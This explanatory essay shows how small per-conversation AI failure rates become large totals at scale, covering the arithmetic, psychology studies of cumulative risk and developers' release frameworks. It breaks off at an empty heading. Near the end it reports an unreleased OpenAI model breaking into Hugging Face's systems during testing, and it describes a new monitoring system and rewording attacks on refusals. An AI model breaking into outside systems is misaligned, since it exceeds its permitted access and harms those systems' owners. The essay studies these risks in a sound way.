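# How small AI failure rates add up at scale, and how developers, regulators and users misjudge the total

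## How a small failure rate becomes a large number of failures

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer for more than a billion people. They sometimes fail, for example by giving medical advice that would injure the person who follows it, explaining to a stranger how to make a poison, or deleting files that the user wanted to keep. Developers test for such failures before they release a model, and often express the result as a number of failures per thousand or per million tries. The total harm depends on both this rate and the number of tries, which for the largest assistants runs to billions of messages a day. A rate that looks negligible in testing can therefore lead to regular failures in use. Whether developers, regulators and users give enough weight to the total is a question for statistics,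 psychology, safety engineering and law.

### Rates, exposure and two formulas

A failure here means one specific bad outcome, defined precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it happened. "A bad answer" is too vague. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the example of working instructions for making chlorine gas. Each output either contains them or does not, so an evaluator can count the failures.

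A failure rate also depends on the unit of exposure, meaning what the evaluator counts as one interaction. The unit may be a message, a conversation, a whole task, or one step by an agent (an AI system that takes actions such as running code or filling in web forms). If every conversation has ten messages, and one conversation in 10 million contains a single failed message, the failure rate is 1 in 10 million per conversation but 1 in 100 million per message. Anyone comparing two published rates therefore needs to check which unit each one uses.

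The calculation requires only two quantities. The per-interaction failure rate, p, is the chance that one interaction produces the specified failure. Exposure, n, is the number of interactions in a stated period, such as a day or a year.

The expected count is the average number of failures over the period. Each interaction adds one failure with chance p and otherwise adds none, so on average it adds p. Averages add up, and n interactions therefore give

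expected count = n × p

This holds even if the interactions influence one another. If some conversations are riskier than others, p is the average risk across them. The result is also an average, so the number of failures on any particular day may be higher or lower.

Sometimes a decision maker cares less about the count than about whether the failure happens at all. The easiest route to that number is through its opposite. One interaction passes without a failure with chance 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another, then the chance that all n of them pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Subtracting from one gives

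chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…, so the chance of at least one failure is close to 1 − e^(−np). This approximation depends only on np, the expected number of failures. The chance is about 1% when np is 0.01 and about 63% when np is 1. Ten million interactions at a failure rate of 1 in 10 million will therefore produce no failures more than a third of the time.

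The assumption that failures are independent may not hold, because one faulty update can spoil many conversations on the same day. Such clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes the formula for the probability of at least one failure inaccurate.

Queries also differ in how dangerous they are, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own chance of failure and multiply the chances of a safe output. When every query has the same chance of failure, their formula is the one above. When the chances differ but are all small, using their average as p barely changes the answer. They focus on the chance of at least one failure because a single failure can be catastrophic when the risks are high-stakes. For failures that each do limited harm, the count is more informative, because once the expected count passes about ten, the chance of at least one failure is practically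 100%, whether there are ten failures or ten thousand.

### An invented assistant

Suppose an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in every 10 million contains a serious failure, such as advice that would injure a person who followed it. The expected number of serious failures is then 10 a day, or about 3,650 a year.

A person who has 10 conversations a day with this assistant has 3,650 a year. If each has a 1 in 10 million chance of going seriously wrong, that person has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of at least one serious failure in a year. (The assistant's yearly failures also number 3,650, but this is a coincidence.) The table shows results for several exposures at the same failure rate.

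| Exposure | Interactions (n) | Expected count (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of 1,000 conversations | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One user for a year | 3,650 | 0.000365 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| A tenth of a day's traffic | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| All users for a day | 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| All users for a year | 36.5 billion | 3,650 | practically certain |

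Cumulative personal risk is the chance that one user meets at least one failure over a period of use, here about 1 in 2,700 a year. Aggregate risk is the risk from all interactions over a stated period, and it can be expressed as an expected count (here 3,650 a year), as the chance of at least one failure, or as both. The two figures describe the same assistant and are consistent. If every user had 10 conversations a day, the assistant would have 10 million users, and a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,700 for each of them gives roughly 3,650 failures a year.

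Whether the personal figure or the total matters depends on who is asking. A person deciding whether to open the app has good reason to look at the personal figure, and may reasonably find it small compared with the other risks they face in a year. The company that runs the assistant is responsible for all 3,650 failures, and it would be strange for it to defend them by saying that each user's share is tiny.

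Personal risk also grows with time. Fifty years of the same habit adds up to 182,500 conversations and a chance of about 1 in 55. This figure leaves out the risk to people who aren't users. If the failure is helping someone make a poison, the victims may never have opened the app.

### How large exposure is today

The invented assistant is smaller than the largest real ones. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays a Bloomberg report of an OpenAI press briefing. In February, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on October 28, 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

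Estimating how many chances a product has to fail requires knowing how often each person uses it, as well as how many users it has. Alphabet's results did not include a figure for daily use of the app. They did include the number of tokens that Google's own models were processing for software developers who connect to them directly, which was nearly 32 billion a minute. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Nobody can convert that volume into a count of failures without knowing how many tokens make up a conversation or a task.

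ChatGPT's traffic figure is better, though older. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes an analysis by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, puts traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* cites internal figures that put the daily number at 1 billion seven months earlier. If an average conversation had ten messages, which is only a guess, the mid-2025 traffic would amount to 250 million conversations a day, two and a half times as many as the invented assistant has.

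The same figures imply that each weekly user sends about three and a half messages a day. Someone who holds 10 conversations a day is therefore a heavy user, and most people's cumulative personal risk would be well below 1 in 2,700. At the same mid-2025 rate, 1.2 billion weekly users would now send more than 4 billion messages a day. This extrapolation may be too low, because people tend to send more messages the longer they use the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a sample of accounts opened since October 2025, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The sample excludes people who sent nothing in the 28 days after opening an account, so it covers only those who began using ChatGPT soon after signing up.

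Exposure grows when more people use the assistant and when each person uses it more. Only the second raises an individual user's cumulative risk. If the user in the example went from 10 conversations a day to 15, the yearly chance of meeting a serious failure would rise from about 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 1,800. Both kinds of growth raise the total number of failures, and they can offset large safety improvements. If a developer makes the assistant ten times safer per conversation while traffic grows tenfold, there will still be 10 failures a day.

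Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give two reasons why a model that shows no failures in testing may still fail in use. The test queries may differ in kind from what real users ask. Even if they are the right kinds of queries, the test may be too small to include the rare one that triggers a failure.

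In the running example, the assistant fails seriously in 1 of every 10 million conversations, so a test of 1,000 conversations would find no failures 9,999 times out of 10,000. If the assistant failed a hundred times as often, in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the same test would still find no failures about 99 times in 100, but after release there would be 1,000 serious failures a day. A developer who knows only that the test found no failures cannot tell these two assistants apart, or distinguish either from one that never fails.

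### Who decides what

Developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research inside sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment among the company's own staff, and external deployment to the public. It links external deployment to protection "at scale" against misuse and misalignment, which is behaviour the model's makers did not intend. Developers have some control over both factors in the expected count, since training and safeguards lower p, while restricting access or widening it in steps limits n.

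Regulators decide which models a law covers, which risks a company must assess, and what it must publish or report. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, already shape company documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices line up with both. OpenAI uses "systemic" risk there to cover what the California act calls catastrophic risk and what the EU act calls systemic risk. These definitions matter for aggregate risk because a failure that falls outside them may go uncounted however often it happens.

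Users decide how far to rely on an assistant, such as whether to check its answer about a drug dose before acting on it. They learn almost nothing about rare failures from their own experience, because even the heavy user in the example would encounter one only about every 2,700 years on average. Their sense of the risk has to come from elsewhere, such as news reports or what the developer publishes.

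Outsiders get much of what they can learn about an AI model from two kinds of document. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so its writer has to defend a conclusion, whereas a system card can list results and leave readers to draw their own. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In established safety engineering, they write, a safety case follows a system from early design until it goes out of service, and they criticise AI researchers for building theirs mostly around what tests show at the moment of release. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions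 throughout their development, and not merely because test flights do not end in crashes.

Safety cases are still new to AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

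### The question in three parts

Developers underweight aggregate risk if they decide on a release from the failure rate and a list of passed tests, without working out how many failures to expect and taking that number into account. Regulators underweight it if the duties they write apply only to a model's capabilities and to single grave events, and not to the total harm from a system in use. Users underweight it if they don't understand how a small chance builds up over repeated use, or if they confuse their own risk with the combined risk to all users.

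A large total does not by itself prove that anybody has misjudged it. A developer could know about the 3,650 serious failures a year, weigh them against the good done in the other 36.5 billion conversations, and still decide to release the assistant. People underweight the total when they estimate it too low or leave it out of a decision that it would have changed. Experiments can detect the first mistake directly by comparing people's estimates with the arithmetic. The second is harder to establish, because when a company's release policy or a law contains no total, its drafters may have overlooked the number, or they may have considered it and chosen another measure.

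## What experiments show about how people judge accumulating risk

Psychologists have been testing how people judge accumulating risk since at least the early 1970s. They tell people the chance of an event on one occasion, ask for its chance over several occasions, and compare the answers with the correct probability. Most people answer incorrectly, but this alone doesn't show that they underestimate the total, because many of the wrong answers are too high. The size and direction of the errors, and the methods people used to reach their answers, are more informative.

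### Marbles, contraceptives and natural hazards

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. The single event might be drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The series might be seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles, putting the marble back each time, where the player wins if at least one draw is red. Most people bet on the single draw, although the series is slightly more likely to win, at 52% against 50%. When winning the series meant drawing a red marble all seven times from a bag with 90% red marbles, most people preferred the series to the single draw, although its chance of winning is only 48%.

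Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of the probability of a compound event are too close to the probability of its parts. They therefore underestimate the chance that something happens at least once and overestimate the chance that it happens every time. For an AI system these are the same mistake, because overestimating the chance that every conversation goes well means underestimating the chance of at least one failure. The bets show the direction of the error but not its size, because the chances in each pair are two percentage points apart and even a small misjudgment could lead to the wrong choice.

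J. K. Doyle asked people to estimate cumulative risks as numbers in four studies published in 1997, which McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009) summarise in *Understanding cumulative risk*. In one scenario, a natural hazard has a probability of 0.005 of striking a person's house in any one year, which means it would damage 5 of every 1,000 such homes. Participants estimated the chance that the house would be hit at least once, or would escape, over periods from one month to 50 years. Other scenarios involved the chance of pregnancy with various contraceptives over periods of up to 25 years.

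If the yearly chance of a hit is 0.5%, the chance of at least one hit in 50 years is 22%. Multiplying the yearly chance by 50 gives 25%, which is close, but someone who thinks the chance stays at its yearly level gets an answer 44 times too low.

Doyle found that 16% of participants failed to see that the chance of being hit by a hazard at least once rises with time, and 28% failed to see this for the chance of pregnancy while using contraceptives. Participants did worse when asked about the chance of escaping harm. For hazards, 25% failed to see that this chance falls with time, and for pregnancy, 50% did. Most of the people who made this mistake thought the chance stayed the same or rose.

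Most of the people who got the direction right tried to calculate. On the at-least-once questions, their most common method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years. Some of them got probabilities above 1 this way, while others abandoned the method when they reached that point. Nobody used the correct formula on these questions, and only two people used it on the questions about escaping harm.

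A 1990 study of contraception by Shaklee and Fischhoff also found that only half of participants realised that the chance of avoiding pregnancy keeps falling over time. Those who realised this often underestimated how fast it falls, and they overlooked how a small difference in yearly risk can become a large one. McCloy and colleagues illustrate this with two drugs that cause a harmful side effect in 1% and 3% of users a year. Over ten years, the risks are 10% and 26%.

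### One problem and three answers

McCloy and colleagues studied why such problems are hard and how to make them easier. In one problem, a village has a yearly outbreak of an infection, and each villager has a 30% chance of catching it in any one year. The task is to work out the chance that someone who lives there for three years catches it at least once.

Out of 1,000 villagers, 300 would catch the infection in the first year, leaving 700 who have never had it. In the second year, 30% of those 700 would catch it, leaving 490. In the third year, 30% of the 490 would catch it, leaving 343. The other 657 would have had the infection at least once, so the answer is 65.7%. The table compares this with the two common mistakes.

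| Method | Never ill after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | Ill at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 30% of those never ill so far (correct) | 700 | 490 | 343 | 657 |
| Remove the same 300 people every year | 700 | 400 | 100 | 900 |
| Assume the number stays the same | 700 | 700 | 700 | 300 |

McCloy and colleagues propose that people reason about chance by picturing the possible outcomes and judging what proportion of them contain the event. This works for short series. If a drug has a 1 in 3 chance of causing harm each time, three doses can turn out in 27 equally likely ways, and 19 of them include at least one harm. Ten doses can turn out in 59,049 ways, which is far too many to picture. Tracking the number of people still unharmed is easier, but it means working out how many of them come to harm each time and then subtracting that number. Someone who forgets to repeat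 the first step removes 300 villagers every year, while someone who always subtracts from the original 1,000 stays at 700. Both mistakes in the table are therefore small slips in a method that would otherwise work, and the team wrote a computer program that reproduces all three answers.

Their first experiment tested whether better wording could prevent the slips. Using pencil and paper, 37 people at Trinity College Dublin, 30 of them undergraduates, solved three problems: the infection problem, one about a contraceptive that fails for 10% of women a year, and one about a fictional fruit that makes 20% of people who eat it ill. Everyone answered year by year or portion by portion. For 19 people, each question drew attention to those who had not yet come to harm. The other 18 answered questions about the whole 1,000 each time.

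The first group got 22.0 of 24 numbers right on average, and the second got 15.4. The participants' written workings showed which method they used on 98% of the problems. They tracked the unharmed group on 65% of all problems, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, subtracted a constant number on 19%, and left the number unchanged on 14%.

McCloy and colleagues also compared problems stated in percentages with problems stated in frequencies, such as "30 out of every 100 people", because some psychologists think people reason better about frequencies. The format made no reliable difference. This was a weak test, since everyone had to answer in numbers of people, even when the problem used percentages.

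In a second experiment, 58 students worked on the fruit problem with step-by-step questions about new cases of harm instead of about people who had escaped it. With the better wording, 18 of 31 students correctly answered how many people would fall ill at least once over three portions, compared with 7 students in the other group.

All three methods in the table begin with the correct figures for the first year, 700 healthy and 300 ill. The students could evidently turn a chance into a number of people, but many of them went wrong when the people in the problem faced the risk again. The expected number of failures needs only the multiplication that the students managed, so it should be easier to grasp than the chance of at least one failure, which needs the step that many got wrong.

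### Averaging and adding

In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) showed participants the chance of an error at each of four steps in a whisky production line, then asked them to estimate the chance of at least one error in the finished product. If the chances are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the correct answer is 7.8%. Adding them gives 8%, and averaging them gives 2%.

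The first experiment tested 40 students at Uppsala University. Half worked on the production line problem, and the other half on a task about viruses and a substance in the blood that required the same calculation but involved no chance. Some participants in each half saw the problem in reverse. For example, they were given the chance of an error-free step and asked for the chance of a flawless product. All participants made 36 judgments without help, then 60 with the correct answer shown after each one, and then the original 36 again along with five new ones.

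In the first round, most people's answers were consistent with averaging, so they judged the chance of an error too low. Training reduced the typical error, measured so that large misses count for more, from 23 percentage points to 9 across all versions, but few people had learned to multiply. Most of those estimating the chance of an error had switched to adding, and some reported a fixed share of the sum, such as 80%, to avoid overshooting. Some participants seemed to multiply, but only in the reversed version of the production line. A second experiment, with another 40 students and simpler combinations of risks, produced a similar pattern.

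In the third experiment, the researchers converted each error probability p into a risk score of −100 × log₂(1 − p), which runs from 0 for no risk to 999 for near certainty. The correct formula multiplies the chances of a safe outcome, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the scores for the four steps add up to the score for the product. After training, the students who used this scale made almost perfect judgments and did better than those who saw the risks as percentages or coloured bars.

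The expected count has the same property, because each interaction adds p to it. This makes adding a much less serious mistake for rare AI failures than for village infections. For the heavy user in the running example, adding gives a yearly risk of 0.000365, which matches the exact formula to three digits. Adding the risks of a day's 100 million conversations gives 10, which is impossible as a probability but correct as an expected count.

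People who average the risks instead get 1 in 10 million, whether there are ten conversations or 100 million. They will therefore not react to growing exposure, and neither will people who leave the risk at its single-occasion level, as some of Doyle's participants did.

The Uppsala results are therefore a concern, because the students began by averaging and changed their method only after dozens of rounds in which they learned the correct total. Experience with the separate events may not be enough to correct the error. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience with the single events that make up a compound one. The participants' estimates then followed the true probabilities more closely, but they still overestimated the chance that all the events would happen. By analogy, someone who has held many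 conversations with an AI assistant might be better at telling which tasks are risky but still overestimate the chance that a long series of conversations will all go well.

The experiments by Juslin and colleagues differ greatly from AI use in one respect. Participants had to combine at most four risks, all shown on the screen, whereas a user thinking about next year's conversations has no list of risks to average or add up.

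### Flood insurance

A wrong estimate does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied both estimates and decisions, using the risk of at least one flood over a long period. Their online survey randomly assigned people either to judge the cumulative risk first or to make insurance choices first, to test whether answering one kind of question affected the other. De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues had described this design in an earlier conference abstract, *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*.

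One group of people severely underestimated the cumulative risk, and another moderately overestimated it. The methods that Doyle and McCloy observed would produce this split. For example, a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. An owner who adds up the yearly risks gets 30%, while one who leaves the risk at its yearly level gets 1%. If half of all owners gave each answer, the average would be 15.5%, which is far from both answers. A study that reports only average judgments can therefore make people look mildly mistaken when half of them are nearly right and the other half are off by a factor of 26.

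People who underestimated the cumulative risk took more risks in their insurance decisions than people who overestimated it. When the researchers stated the cumulative risk for the relevant period, people's judgments and choices both improved. De La Maza and colleagues warn that the common practice of giving only the yearly risk could expose the public to "harm they would not accept when fully informed".

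The flood study is the closest parallel to a developer publishing only a failure rate per conversation. The yearly flood risk and the per-conversation rate are both correct, but readers must work out for themselves how the risk adds up with repetition. A substantial group in the study could not do this, and they chose less protection. The parallel applies to one person's cumulative risk, not to the total across all users.

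### Safety in numbers

In 1998 the psychologist Yamaguchi asked Japanese students to imagine visiting a foreign city where an infectious disease was spreading, and to judge how likely they were to catch it. Some imagined travelling alone and others in a group of ten or more. The larger the group, the lower the students judged their own chance. Other scenarios, such as exposure to a carcinogen, produced the same pattern, with the sharpest drop between being alone and being one of ten.

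A later attempt to reproduce the effect in the United States succeeded in only two of six scenarios. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, then tried again with students in California. In their first experiment, they asked 31 students to imagine that they had eaten contaminated food in a restaurant or drunk contaminated water at home. The questionnaire gave the number of people exposed (1, 10, 100 or 1,000) and the chance that an exposed person would become seriously ill or develop cancer (1% or 20%). The students marked their "gut feeling" about their own chance on a 12-point scale.

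Each person's chance was printed on the page, so the group size was irrelevant, but the students still judged their own risk lower when more people shared it. Of the 29 students whose answers the researchers could analyse, only one tended to judge it higher.

Yamaguchi thought the cause was a rule of thumb that people are safer in groups, which is often true when the danger is a mugger or a predator. Price and Matthews suspected a simpler cause. A risk is the ratio of people harmed to people exposed, and the scenarios made the number exposed much more noticeable than the number harmed. They tested this with a lottery in which each player had a stated chance of winning or losing $50. People judged both outcomes less likely when there were more players. A feeling of safety in groups can't easily explain why they also thought winning was less likely.

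The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where the researchers also stated how many players the lottery would select. In a fourth, they gave the number of people that a health threat would harm but not the number exposed, and participants judged their own risk higher when told that more people would be harmed.

If these results carry over to AI, telling a user that an assistant has a billion other users could make the user feel safer without changing the risk. A headline about 10 serious failures a day could have the opposite effect if it omits that they occurred across 100 million conversations. Both reactions are errors about personal risk. Neither experiment asked people to judge the total number of victims or whether it was acceptable, so the results don't show whether a large user base also makes the total seem less serious.

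### When people give small risks too much weight

Other research seems to contradict the idea that people neglect small risks. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, people act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are. This would help explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy that costs more than it pays out on average.

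In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) found that the effect is even stronger when people decide about precautions. In the first of their five experiments, 60 students at the University of Warwick made hundreds of choices between a certain amount and a risky one. Fifteen chose, for example, between paying £20 to insure luggage worth £400 and taking a 1% chance of losing it. Another 15 faced the same numbers as a plain gamble, choosing between a sure loss of £20 and a 1% chance of losing £400. The other 30 chose between possible gains.

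A 1% chance of losing £400 costs £4 on average, so £20 is a high price for avoiding it. The researchers counted a response as risk-averse when a person would accept a sure loss bigger than the average loss from the risk. At the lowest probabilities, 100% of the responses about insurance and 90% of those about the gamble were risk-averse. At high probabilities, the figures were 60% and 17%. The later experiments suggested a reason for the difference. People exaggerated a risk more when they could easily think of examples of the event, even though the researchers had told them the exact probability.

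These results are compatible with the flood study because Kusev and colleagues measured how much weight people give to a single stated probability, while De La Maza and colleagues measured what people think a repeated risk adds up to. A homeowner could treat a 1% yearly flood risk as if it were 3%, assume the total risk over 30 years is also 3%, and still be far below the correct 26%.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews research that compares two ways of learning about a risk. Some participants read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others see only two buttons on a screen, and each press draws one outcome from a hidden gamble. In the most common version, they may press as often as they like before making one choice that counts.

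Given a choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3, most people who read a description of the options choose the sure loss, as though the 10% were higher than it is, while most who learn by pressing buttons choose the gamble, as though it were lower. For rare outcomes with a probability of 5% or lower, the two groups' choices differ by an average of 13.3 percentage points. When the choice is between a risky option and a safe one, as in this example, the average difference across studies is 18.7 points.

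Part of the explanation may be what people happen to see. Someone who presses the button for the gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss, and then has no reason to fear it. Hertwig and Wulff define overweighting and underweighting relative to the true probabilities, which may differ from the frequencies a person has experienced. A person can therefore learn accurately from a short run of good luck and still underweight the risk.

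Hertwig and Wulff also give an example from outside the laboratory. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. A journalist who woke up in Seoul to news of another launch found the hotel's breakfast buffet full and nobody alarmed. Yet South Koreans reacted quickly and forcefully to COVID-19. Many observers attributed this reaction to a frightening outbreak of a related virus, MERS, in 2015. People seem to have grown calm about missile tests after many passed without harming them, whereas the harm from MERS made them more careful about COVID-19.

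### AI users and professionals

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so applying them to AI users means extrapolating from floods, contraceptives and lotteries to much smaller risks. The smallest yearly or single-occasion risks above are 0.5% and 1%. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million is 50,000 times smaller than the 0.5% yearly hazard in Doyle's scenario. People might overweight such a small probability too, or they might treat it as zero.

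Users may underweight rare failures because most have read no failure statistics and judge an assistant by using it, much as the participants who pressed buttons judged a gamble. Even a heavy user of the hypothetical assistant would almost never encounter a serious failure. If serious failures were a hundred times as common, about 96 of every 100 heavy users would still go a year without one.

People may learn even less about risk from using AI than from pressing the buttons in the experiments, because a button press always reveals the outcome. Someone who follows bad medical advice may recover slowly and never trace the problem to the conversation, and a failure that users don't notice can't make them more careful.

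Users might also overrate the risk. They read news stories about people whom an assistant has harmed, and a vivid story may stick in the memory. The results of Kusev and colleagues suggest that this would make people take more precautions than the probability warrants. Small, common errors, such as an invented book title, might make users check everything or might persuade them that the errors are harmless. A light user who follows the news could therefore overrate the same risk that a heavy user ignores. Researchers could test this by giving people an assistant with a known, low rate of serious errors and recording over several weeks how often they check its answers.

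Individual users may lose little by underweighting rare failures, because each user's risk is small and checking every answer takes time. It would be much more serious if developers and regulators did the same.

Professionals also differ from the participants in Dublin, Uppsala, California and Warwick, who were nearly all students. A safety team can look up the formula and use a computer for the arithmetic. Juslin and colleagues argue that people resort to adding and averaging because exact calculation soon exceeds what they can hold in working memory. A spreadsheet removes that limit, so there is little reason to think that professionals who calculate the total get it badly wrong.

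Experts may still be swayed by experience. Hertwig and Wulff stress that experts, like laypeople, learn about risks from both descriptions and experience. A doctor can consult the statistics on a treatment but also remembers how earlier patients fared. Researchers have found that medical judgments, too, differ between these two ways of learning. A team that has watched a model pass thousands of test conversations has also learned from experience, and its members may feel safer than the size of the test justifies.

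Professionals also have to think of calculating the total. The students in Dublin answered a booklet question about how many people would fall ill. A team about to release a model considers how many failures to expect only if someone on the team raises the question or the company's release rules require an answer.

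## What developers' release rules count and what they leave out

Twelve AI companies have published release rules, under names such as "frontier safety framework" or "preparedness framework". The rules describe which dangers the company looks for in a new model and what must be in place before release. A company can base its decision on what the model can do, how often it fails a test, or how much harm to expect once people are using it. Only the expected harm requires the company to estimate how much the model will be used.

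### xAI's two failure rates

In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, set two numerical "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. For biological and chemical weapons, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal test. xAI had built the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, using both harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For honesty, a model had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

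Both limits are rates per test query, so they stay the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 conversations with an assistant contains a restricted question, and the model answers such questions as often in real use as in the test. The running example, with 100 million conversations a day, would receive 1,000 restricted questions daily. The table compares it with a small rival and with the same assistant after tenfold growth. All the volumes are invented.

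| Assistant | Conversations a day | Restricted questions a day | Answer rate | Within xAI's 2025 limit? | Restricted answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rival | 1 million | 10 | 6% | No | 219 |
| Running example | 100 million | 1,000 | 4% | Yes | 14,600 |
| Running example after growth | 1 billion | 10,000 | 4% | Yes | 146,000 |

The limit would keep the rival off the market but allow an assistant that gives out more than 600 times as many restricted answers. It also treats two models with the same 4% failure rate alike, even if repeated attempts work on only one of them. If every rewording of a refused question had a separate 4% chance of success, a person would have an even chance of getting an answer within 17 attempts. If the model instead always answered the same 4% of questions and refused the rest, rewording a refused question would not help.

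The MASK limit, which a model could meet while lying in 49% of the test cases, is even harder to turn into a total. The test pressures models to lie, which most users never do, so multiplying its result by daily traffic would produce a meaningless number.

xAI's newer framework, in force since June 30, 2026, contains neither limit. xAI (2026) now estimates the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, adds a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are "acceptable". Its review of the risk that remains after safeguards takes into account the scale of harm as well as its probability. In principle this is an improvement, because scale and probability are what a total is made of, and the 2025 limits contained no measure of scale. But xAI gives no figure for what it would accept. An outsider with access to the test could have checked whether a Grok model answered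 fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Nobody outside the company can check whether a risk is acceptable when the company hasn't said how much risk that is.

### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development.

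OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
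- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it after the event.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

The criteria fit a single catastrophe much better than an accumulation of smaller harms. Suppose each of the running example's 3,650 serious failures a year gravely injures one person. The yearly total would reach the "thousands of people" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, yet the risk would probably not qualify for tracking. People received dangerous medical advice long before 2021, so the outcome is not new. Some of the injuries may be instantaneous or beyond remedy, but the total is neither, because the injuries are spread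 over a year and the developer could correct the model after the first few. OpenAI also measures capabilities, whereas bad advice is a failure that may become less frequent as models become more capable.

OpenAI explains this focus in a footnote, saying that its other safety work covers many less severe harms and that it set a high bar here so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. A persuasive model could do great harm by nudging millions of people slightly, without any one conversation standing out. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that someone can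 measure.

OpenAI's framework takes some account of exposure. OpenAI commits to evaluating how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", with safeguards taken into account, and it describes the danger at the High biological level as a rise in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks. A frequency is a count over time, as is an expected total. But OpenAI puts no number on that frequency, so it leaves open when safeguards have reduced the risk enough. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

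OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded its coming Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company, during testing. The most concrete change was a new monitoring system that samples every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI made it compulsory for its more capable models during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is graded on the results.

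Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying its old thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The safety posts OpenAI listed for October 7 to November 9 include updates to system cards and a new tool for stopping AI workloads, but no revised framework. The changes so far should catch failures sooner, but the thresholds are still based on capability and set no limit on expected harm.

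### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a study of twelve companies

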